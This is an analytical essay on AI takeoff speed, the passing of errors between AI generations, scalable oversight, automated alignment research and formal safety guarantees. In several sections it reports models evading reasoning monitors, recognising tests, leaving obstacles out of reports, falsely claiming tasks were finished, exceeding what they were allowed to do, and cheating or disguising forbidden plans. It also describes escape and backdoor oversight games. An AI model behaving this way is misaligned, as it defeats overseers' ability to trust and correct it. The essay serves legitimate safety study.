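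The number of months between the two levels depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the second level is a year's progress beyond the first at the original pace. Developers would then have four three-month rounds to study plotting that can't yet succeed, but only one if progress were four times as fast. Yudkowsky is right that a slower takeoff doesn't remove the step from Before to After, but speed still affects how well prepared people are for it.

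### Would three years change the conclusion?

In the discussion of *The Problem*, a defender of the essay asked whether a three-year window with nearly human-level AIs would change its message. Shlegeris said that such a window would make AI takeover look about three times less likely. People could study those AIs, use them for research and improve their defences, and everyone would see that AI was a very big deal.

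He still put the chance of AI takeover at about 35%, so he did not dispute MIRI's alarm. His main complaint was that the essay left out a stage of development that many informed readers consider decisive, not that MIRI's recommendations were wrong. He compared this to warning that America will be invaded on the east coast when the invasion may come on the west. Both threats might call for a larger army, but readers couldn't judge the argument properly.

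Another participant, who sided with MIRI, thought that people hoping to use the window were too confident about what it would look like. The participant granted that each of their hopes had some chance of working out, but thought the hopes seemed likely to fail together, so having many of them wasn't very reassuring. Yudkowsky doubted that two extra years would save Anthropic's plans in any case.

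A threefold reduction in risk is large. If the chance of takeover were 60% without the window, the window would cut it to 20%. No other measure discussed so far has as clear a case for saving as many lives on average. But 20% is far above any risk that Russell, for example, would accept. Someone who wants the risk to be extremely low can therefore agree with Shlegeris about the window and still oppose building superintelligence.

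### When a good average is enough

In 2021 Christiano described the conditions under which imperfect alignment is good enough. He called a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 insurance claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong, at a cost of £500 each. If its makers take a month to notice the pattern and retrain it, the errors will cost about £150,000. The company will survive that loss and the retrained AI should do better, so nobody needs proof that the AI will never make a mistake.

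The condition fails if the AI could do irreparable harm within that month, for instance by seizing control of the company's computers or corrupting the data that its makers use to retrain it. Whether a situation is low-stakes therefore depends on how quickly harm can happen compared with how quickly people can correct the AI. With the same AI, a job might go from low-stakes to high-stakes if large payments went through at once instead of waiting a week for approval.

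Christiano's condition gives developers the practical aim of keeping AIs in low-stakes jobs for as long as possible by limiting what they can do quickly and speeding up repairs. A fast takeoff makes this harder, because the harm an AI can do in a given time may grow faster than developers can shorten the time repairs take.

### One AI or many

The economist Robin Hanson has long disputed Yudkowsky's expectation that one AI will pull far ahead of the rest. *Tracing the steps* cites his point that language, farming and industry each made growth roughly ten times faster, yet the people who had them first didn't take over the world. That is true, although Britain, which industrialized first, came to rule about a quarter of the world.

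The case for near-perfect safety measures doesn't depend on Hanson being wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed. Harms also sees no reason why several AIs couldn't take off in parallel.

A commenter on Harms's post raised a deeper objection, that there may never be a single critical try. He compared AI to the genetic enhancement of humans. If the technology kept improving, enhanced people would eventually surpass everyone else, but they would take over companies and governments gradually, and nobody would build "the superhuman" on a single day. In the same way, AIs might gain control in waves, and people could use what they learned from each wave to correct the next.

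Another commenter answered that the point of no return might come long before anyone noticed it. By one estimate in the same discussion, more than a tenth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, already depended on AI in 2025, and people were using this as an argument against a ban. The longer a gradual takeover lasts, the harder it may be to reverse. A slow takeoff gives people more chances to correct AI, but they also have to remain able and willing to use them.

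### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which had given METR access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, it was 1.9 times.

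METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, but considered that figure very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and taking some part in more than 90%. If most of the speed-up does come from AI's own work, limiting only the computing power for training might slow AI progress less than people expect.

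METR's figure may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Thomas Kwa of METR has also argued that faster coding needn't speed up research by the same amount. If researchers spend half their time on things AI can't speed up, even instant coding would only double their output. But METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

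Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

The evidence for discontinuities is weaker. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes the jump that came with Anthropic's Mythos model. A jump of that size skips about six months of intermediate progress, or two three-month rounds. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggests that Anthropic may have used far more computing power than usual, since Mythos costs about five times as much to use. The company couldn't keep repeating such an increase. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating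 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of newer, unreleased models make the pattern look more like a general acceleration than a single step.

OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text before any further training. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, these figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. GPT-5.2 was still much more useful than GPT-4 because other kinds of training had improved. Overall progress can therefore look smooth even when one component of it jumps, and developers whose safeguards depend on that component may have little warning.

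None of these jumps resembles a leap from harmless AI to unstoppable AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is*, thinks that sudden, large leaps now look unlikely, but that AI could still go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years. He relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought.

In models of this kind, once AIs do all the research, better AIs get more of it done, but each further improvement is harder to find. If the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty, each doubling of the software's efficiency takes less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last, the fifth will take less than six weeks. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance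 that such a process would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten.

The table shows how these speeds would change the number of rounds from 12. It assumes that the dangerous window would last three years at the pace before October 2025, and that a round still takes three months.

| Pace of progress | Length of the window | Complete rounds |
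|---|---|---|
| As before October 2025 | 36 months | 12 |
| 1.3 times as fast (bottom of METR's range) | 28 months | 9 |
| 1.9 times as fast (Anthropic's index) | 19 months | 6 |
| 3 times as fast (top of METR's range) | 12 months | 4 |
| 10 times as fast (ten years in one) | 3.6 months | 1 |

Nobody knows how long the window is, so the table is mainly useful for comparing its rows. The acceleration that METR measured would be enough to halve the number of rounds from twelve to six. Assuming 20 faults, as before, that would raise the chance that at least one survives from about 0.5% to about 27%. The risk would rise this much without a discontinuity or a single dominant AI, and in a takeoff that still lasted more than a year and a half.

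The number of rounds would stay at 12 if AI sped up repairs as much as everything else. It might, since AIs can also search for faults and test remedies. But safety work may include more tasks that are hard to specify and check, which METR's estimate leaves out. Anthropic calculated that it used 6% of its research and development computing power for safety in one week of July 2026.

Three months may also be optimistic, since Anthropic took about seven months to discover the break-in of January 2026. METR's assessment lasted 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed one training run in July, another in August–September and a third in September–October.

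## Whether an imperfect AI would correct its successors' errors or compound them

Many plans for aligning a superintelligence, including Leike's, depend on AI doing much of the work, with each generation helping to align the next. If a roughly aligned AI makes its successor better aligned than itself, developers can start with imperfect methods and improve on them. If it passes on its errors and adds new ones, a small flaw could become a large one over many generations.

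### The ravine and the balance beam

Christiano made the best-known case for optimism in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed about what it is doing and leaves them in control. Most AIs would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an AI with a distorted version of its makers' preferences would pass the distortion on. But a corrigible AI wants its successors to share its makers' preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it knows that its makers would want that understanding to improve.

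Suppose a decorator wrongly believes that a client likes green. If he simply wants the house to be green, he will hire assistants who paint it green. If he wants the client to be happy, he will hire assistants who ask her, and they will soon learn that she prefers blue.

Christiano concludes that corrigible AIs lie in a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that starts close enough to what people want will lead to successors that come closer still. He therefore expects a series of AIs to recover from slips that pessimists think would be fatal. He also thinks it is fairly easy to start close enough, because even without a precise model of people, an AI can predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button.

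Christiano admits that some errors would still stop an AI from correcting itself. If an AI cooperates only because it has nearly the same long-term goals as its makers, the slight difference can turn them into adversaries. An AI that learns to be corrigible may also stop being so in situations unlike its training. Yudkowsky worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is smarter. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, so it wouldn't be a separate principle for the AI to reconsider.

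Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that this process would fix the visible faults and then stall. He imagines a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks, which are easy to fix. Most of the work is predicting how the ocean will differ from the lake, and once the ship passes every test, more lake tests won't help with that.

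An AI's fault may appear only after it has run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. People sometimes follow a habit for years and drop it as soon as they examine it, without having known that they would. Similarly, an AI might sincerely want to report its faults but find none until it reflects on its goals, and by then it may no longer want to help.

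A commenter asked Gillen why an AI couldn't go through an in-between period when it has begun to notice a problem and still wants to tell somebody. Another pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with many doubts along the way. Gillen accepted that this could happen with an AI, but he expects many such changes to be too fast or too messy to catch. He thinks the iterative approach is almost certain to fail. He bases that estimate on imagining in detail the faults that tests would miss, and he concedes that this could lead him to count far-fetched ones.

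### A simple model of inherited error

Suppose we could express an AI's misalignment as one number, its error. Each AI passes on *r* times its error to its successor, and building the successor adds a new error *d*:

next error = *r* × present error + *d*.

Nobody has measured *r* or *d* for real AIs, so this model is only an illustration. If *r* is 0.5 and *d* is 1%, the error settles at 2%, because half of 2% plus 1% is 2%. The table starts with an error of 10% and keeps *d* at 1%.

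| *r* | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.3% | 2.0% | Settles at 2% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 6.6% | 5.5% | Settles at 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 15% | 20% | Grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 12% | 22% | 42% | Grows without limit |

Whenever *r* is below 1, the error settles at *d*/(1 − *r*), however large it was at the start. Christiano in effect claims that *r* is below 1 for any AI inside the basin. Outside it, *r* could be much higher. Suppose *r* is 0.5 while the error is below 10%, but 1.5 above that, and each generation normally adds 1 point of new error. The error can stay at 2% for many generations. If one training run then goes badly and adds 12 points, the error jumps to 13%, and the next two generations take it to about 21% and 32%.

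Gillen's hidden faults behave as though *r* were 1, because nobody can see them to remove them. Suppose each generation removes half the visible error it inherits, then adds 0.9 points of visible error and 0.1 points of hidden error. After 20 generations, the visible error is steady at 1.8%, but the hidden error has reached 2% and is still growing. The developers' test results would have looked equally good for most of that time.

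### Risk over many generations

An error that stays the same size from one generation of AI to the next can still lead to disaster if people keep building new AIs. With a 1% chance of catastrophe per generation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk stays below 2%, no matter how many generations follow.

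The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it is 1% for the first generation, half of 1% for the second, a third of 1% for the third and so on, it keeps falling, but a catastrophe is still certain eventually. The total risk grows very slowly in this case, though, reaching only about 5% after 100 generations and 13% after a million.

An imperfect safety measure can therefore suffice in the long run only if the error it lets through keeps shrinking. Even if each AI passes on less error than it inherited (*r* < 1), the error stops falling once it reaches *d*/(1 − *r*), where *d* is the new error added in each generation. Developers therefore also have to make fewer new mistakes each time. The same error may also do more damage in a more capable AI. If each generation has 20% less error, but a given error is 50% more likely to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises by 20% per generation (0.8 × 1.5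 = 1.2).

The alternative is to stop after a few generations. If each generation carries a constant 1% risk, the total risk over ten generations is just under 10%, which is still terrible but not close to certainty.

### What models pass on

Experiments have found that one model can inherit traits from another in ways that are hard to detect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes work by Cloud and colleagues, who told a model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes showed a preference for cats too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model may also pick up traits related to its teacher's. A developer who read the training data would find nothing wrong. However, the first paper's title indicates that the effect may come from LoRA, a form of training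 that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that even aligned models can become misaligned when researchers train them on their own safe answers, and that the damage can build up over several rounds. By contrast, *SAHOO* (2026) reports that models improved on three kinds of task over repeated cycles while their alignment stayed stable. Its method measures how far the model's output drifts in meaning, wording and structure, and enforces fixed constraints. It's unclear whether this would work on a model that tried to hide its drift.

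These experiments suggest that *r* depends on the training method. The choice of judge also matters. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that an AI judge's blind spots may get worse each round if developers retrain it on outputs it previously selected. The survey also cautions that well-known demonstrations of misbehaviour, such as models pretending to be aligned, don't by themselves show that errors grow from one update to the next.

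The evidence from OpenAI's recent models is mixed. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it is allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did, so hardly any of this type of error carried over to the newer model.

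The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

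### When the weaker AI is the guard

If each AI has to check a stronger successor, the chance of success depends on how often a weaker AI can catch a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this by having language models play four games. In each game, one side (the "Guard") has to detect or stop the other (the "Houdini"):

- In **Mafia**, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them.
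- In **Debate**, a judge hears two models argue opposite answers to a question and has to pick the right one.
- In **Backdoor Code**, a reviewer checks a program for a hidden malicious function.
- In **Wargames**, a monitor tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping, and a third model decides what happens.

Engels and colleagues rated each model's skill in both roles with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten points in eleven games. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability.

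They used these lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The success rates fall as the gap widens.

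Smaller steps help only if the task favours the Guard. Suppose both sides gain one point of skill per point of general ability, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage against a Houdini of equal general ability. If the final Houdini is 800 points stronger than the first Guard, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. Using more than four steps lowers the overall success rate. Without the Guard's advantage, one step succeeds 1% of the time and two steps succeed slightly less often.

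In the fitted lines for Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. Backdoor Code was the only game where Houdinis gained more. Developers may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight that get easier as both sides improve.

Engels and colleagues call the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They suggest that more realistic versions of their games could help to estimate it. If the same risk *p* recurs with every new round of oversight, and any failure is permanent, the number of rounds until the chance of having kept control falls to one half is

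log(½) / log(1 − *p*).

That is about 69 rounds if *p* is 1%, but fewer than seven if *p* is 10%. With a new round every six months, people would have an even chance of keeping control for 34 years in the first case and a little over three in the second.

The success rates from the games shouldn't go into this formula as they stand. The Houdinis were told to beat the Guards, so the results don't measure how often an AI would try. If only one successor in twenty would try, and oversight stopped 10% of those that did, the risk per round would be 4.5%, not 90%. Playing an escaping AI in a story is also much easier than actually escaping. The models played only single steps, and the estimates for several steps come from theory. In practice, a mistake at one step might make a mistake at the next more or less likely.

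### AI as an alignment researcher

AIs can already repair some faults in other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each team of five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten faults in a small open model. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result with the others.

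The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which human researchers had suggested methods, the agents beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, however, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without making the model less capable. Chen and colleagues stress the scale of the search, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and they paid the researchers $150.

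One of Chen and colleagues' experiments is close to what Christiano describes. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the model's score in automated audits to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. But the early version had already had some alignment training, the gap in ability between Sonnet and Opus was very small, and the audits covered only the same ten faults. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

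Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that a reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed suspected cheating, so the checker may have shared the agents' blind spots.

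The agents knew which fault to fix and received a score for every attempt. AI does worse when it has to decide what is worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had discussed each pair and strongly preferred one proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

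With only 92 pairs, each score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion.

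*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested research judgement by having six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then comparing these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. They often picked the same topics as the researchers but rarely the same specific approaches. Together with *TASTE*, this suggests that AI's research judgement lags well behind its ability to run experiments. A low score isn't proof of bad judgement, though, since a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score zero.

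### Handing over the judgement

In 2025 Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, each wrote about how people might hand alignment research to AI, as Leike hopes to do. Clymer called this "passing the buck." Carlsmith thought people had a real chance of automating the research safely, but could fail in many ways.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examine a plan based partly on these essays. Under the plan, Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1 and estimate the chance that it is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the chance is low enough, Agent N+1 helps to assess Agent N+2, and so on up to superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could end in catastrophe even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

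Their main concern is work that people are bad at judging, such as deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. Training an AI on human approval teaches it to produce work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers won't be looking for. Some errors are still easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

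An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Suppose people start with a 50% estimate that Agent N+1 is scheming, and ten papers each find evidence that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. The estimate falls to about 0.1% if the papers are independent, but only to 33% if they all depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence. It becomes harder to tell which case applies as the agents produce more research.

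Human research has these problems too, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much worse AI would make them. Science usually corrects its mistakes because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, since an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. Their argument holds once an AI can do irreversible harm. Before then, developers can learn how far to trust an agent by comparing its predictions about its successor with how the successor turns out.

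Bowkis and colleagues describe Carlsmith's remedy as understanding training well enough to predict how AIs that learn on easy tasks will perform on hard ones. Another remedy is to break hard judgements into smaller ones that people can check, but nobody yet has a good way to recombine them when they depend on each other. AISI also tests for deliberate sabotage, which the plan's critics set aside. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* warns that misbehaviour in safety research could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

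Chen and colleagues also see a risk that alignment will keep improving but still fall behind capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but faults that appear only when an AI works alone for several days would take far longer to study. Progress in capability is also easier to measure.

A roughly aligned AI could help even then, by advising people to wait. Gillen sees one good outcome from having AIs improve AIs, in which the engineers or the AIs realise they can't find and fix faults well enough. They would then push for a pause while researchers develop AI whose beliefs and goals people can read directly.

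## What a mathematical guarantee could cover, and what it leaves out

Some researchers want developers to prove, before switching an AI on, that it will stay within stated limits. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that powerful AI needs the kind of theoretical foundation that made bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but failures fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better. Dalrymple and Skalse's 15 co-authors include Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

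### The parts of a guarantee

A guaranteed safe AI, in their sense, comes with three things:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what people don't know about them.
- **A safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

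Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a program of a few hundred lines can check the verifier's proof even if it is enormous. People therefore don't need to trust the AI that found the proof, or even understand how it works.

A proof that an AI is "guaranteed safe" may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of that limit, if it becomes more accurate with more computing time. A "guaranteed safe" AI could therefore still have a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each year. Someone would still have to decide whether that chance is low enough, and Dalrymple and colleagues would like society to decide by public deliberation. Their proposal is a form of probabilistic safety, in which the probability comes from stated assumptions as well as from counting failures.

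### A water tank and a chatbot

The method works well for a device with simple, known physics. Suppose a neural network opens and closes the inlet valve of a water tank, and the specification is that the tank never holds more than 1,000 litres. In the world model, water enters at no more than 5 litres a second and the valve takes at most 2 seconds to close. A sensor measures the contents every second and is never wrong by more than 2 litres. The designers add a rule that overrides the network and closes the valve whenever the sensor shows 980 litres or more.

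When the sensor shows less than 980 litres, the tank holds less than 982. At most 5 more litres can enter before the next reading. If that reading triggers the rule, at most 10 more can enter while the valve closes. This proves that the tank never holds more than 997 litres. The rule overrides the network, so the limit applies even if the network is badly trained or acts to flood the building.

But if the valve sticks, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the world model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, the system stays safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a million and each step is a day, this minimum is 99.96% for a year. If each step is a second, it is about 92% for a day and practically zero for a year.

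Designers can improve on this by checking the model while the system runs. If the volume of water ever rises by more than 5 litres a second, the model must be wrong, and a backup can shut off the mains. They can also prove safety for a limited period, and shut the system down when it ends unless they can renew the proof.

People are harder to model than water. Engineers have built models like this for the controllers of aircraft and self-driving cars, but a model for a car also has to account for pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow for a range of things each person might do, and the verifier would then have to prove safety for all of them. Allowing for that range doesn't make the tank's safety harder to prove, because the proof works however much water people draw off.

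The method does not work for an AI that talks to people. Suppose the specification is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, and the chatbot tells someone that adults can take up to eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets a day. That is fine for most adults, but it could damage the liver of a user who is also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. A proof that the answer is safe would need a world model that covers the user's health, their other medicines and what they will do next. If the proof instead had to hold for everything a user might do, only a chatbot that told people almost nothing would pass, because somebody could misuse almost any useful answer.

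The designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, which nobody has. The designers could also use a proxy for harm, such as a score that predicts doctors' ratings, but they would then face Goodhart's law again.

Narrower guarantees about the same chatbot are much easier to prove. A proof could show, for instance, that the computer running it can't send data to any address outside an approved list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with modest aims, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips with a remote off switch, and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. Such proofs could strengthen barriers like those that failed in 2026, though they wouldn't make an AI aligned. They would have to cover settings as well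 as code, because a configuration mistake let Anthropic's models reach the internet.

### Is writing the proof still the hard part?

In 2024, proving even fairly simple facts about a program took highly specialised labour. AI has since taken over much of that work. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Writing both the code and the proof from a specification alone is harder. AI managed this 27% of the time in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and 82% of the time in the language Dafny.

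On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

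A computer checked the 17 million lines, so people only had to make sure that the statement it had proved was the Riemann hypothesis. With the standard definitions in place, that statement takes only a few lines, and mathematicians have known what they wanted to prove since 1859. But nobody can write a few lines that mean "this AI will not cause a catastrophe" and get experts to agree on them.

The main obstacle has therefore moved towards the specification and the world model. Nora Ammann, who runs a research programme on such guarantees for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), expects this to continue. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, so people need to check both carefully.

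AI can help with that work too, by suggesting specifications or finding cases where two of them conflict. But its help is harder to trust here than in writing proofs, because a small program can check a proof, while only people can judge whether a specification describes what they want.

Some proofs are also hard to find today. A statement about a particular neural network with billions of learned numbers may be true and still have no proof short enough for a computer to find. Ammann thinks it may be impractical to prove directly that a network controlling a power grid will keep the grid stable. Her programme is studying certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check.

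A pendulum, for example, loses energy to friction whenever it swings, so we can know without calculating any of its movements that it must eventually come to rest. For a complicated system, engineers can train an AI to find a quantity that behaves like the pendulum's energy, then check that this quantity always falls.

### ARIA's change of course and the new institutes

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has run since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. Its original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's outputs.

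In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He thought ordinary models would soon have many of the skills he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools that AI agents can use to build models and proofs.

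It later also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. This work has a good precedent in HACMS, an American military programme in which software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. Such software used to be too expensive to write on a large scale, but AI may change that.

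The new focus on software makes sense because specifications are clearest there, but it is also a retreat from the original ambition of placing a gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the world. A verified phone or firewall is one strong layer of defense among weaker ones.

Others are working on the missing definitions. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had just won the Fields Medal, announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI's risks. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, names Andrew Critch of Berkeley as co-founder and reports that the funder Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million. The institute is hiring dozens of theorists, but its first research semester doesn't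 begin until January 2027, so it has no results yet.

Tsimerman says in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, "We don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence." The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who sits on the institute's advisory panel, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that Tsimerman expects an international treaty to do far more for safety, especially in the short term. But Gowers notes that if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

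Another new body, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), draws on cryptography, which has turned vague ideas about secrecy into definitions precise enough for proofs. It also plans to study whether guarantees for separate parts still hold when those parts form a larger system.

### Objections to the proposal

The most detailed case against expecting much from proofs is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which argues that they apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that certain bugs wouldn't make the lander's software fail, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure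 rate only from about 50% to 40%.

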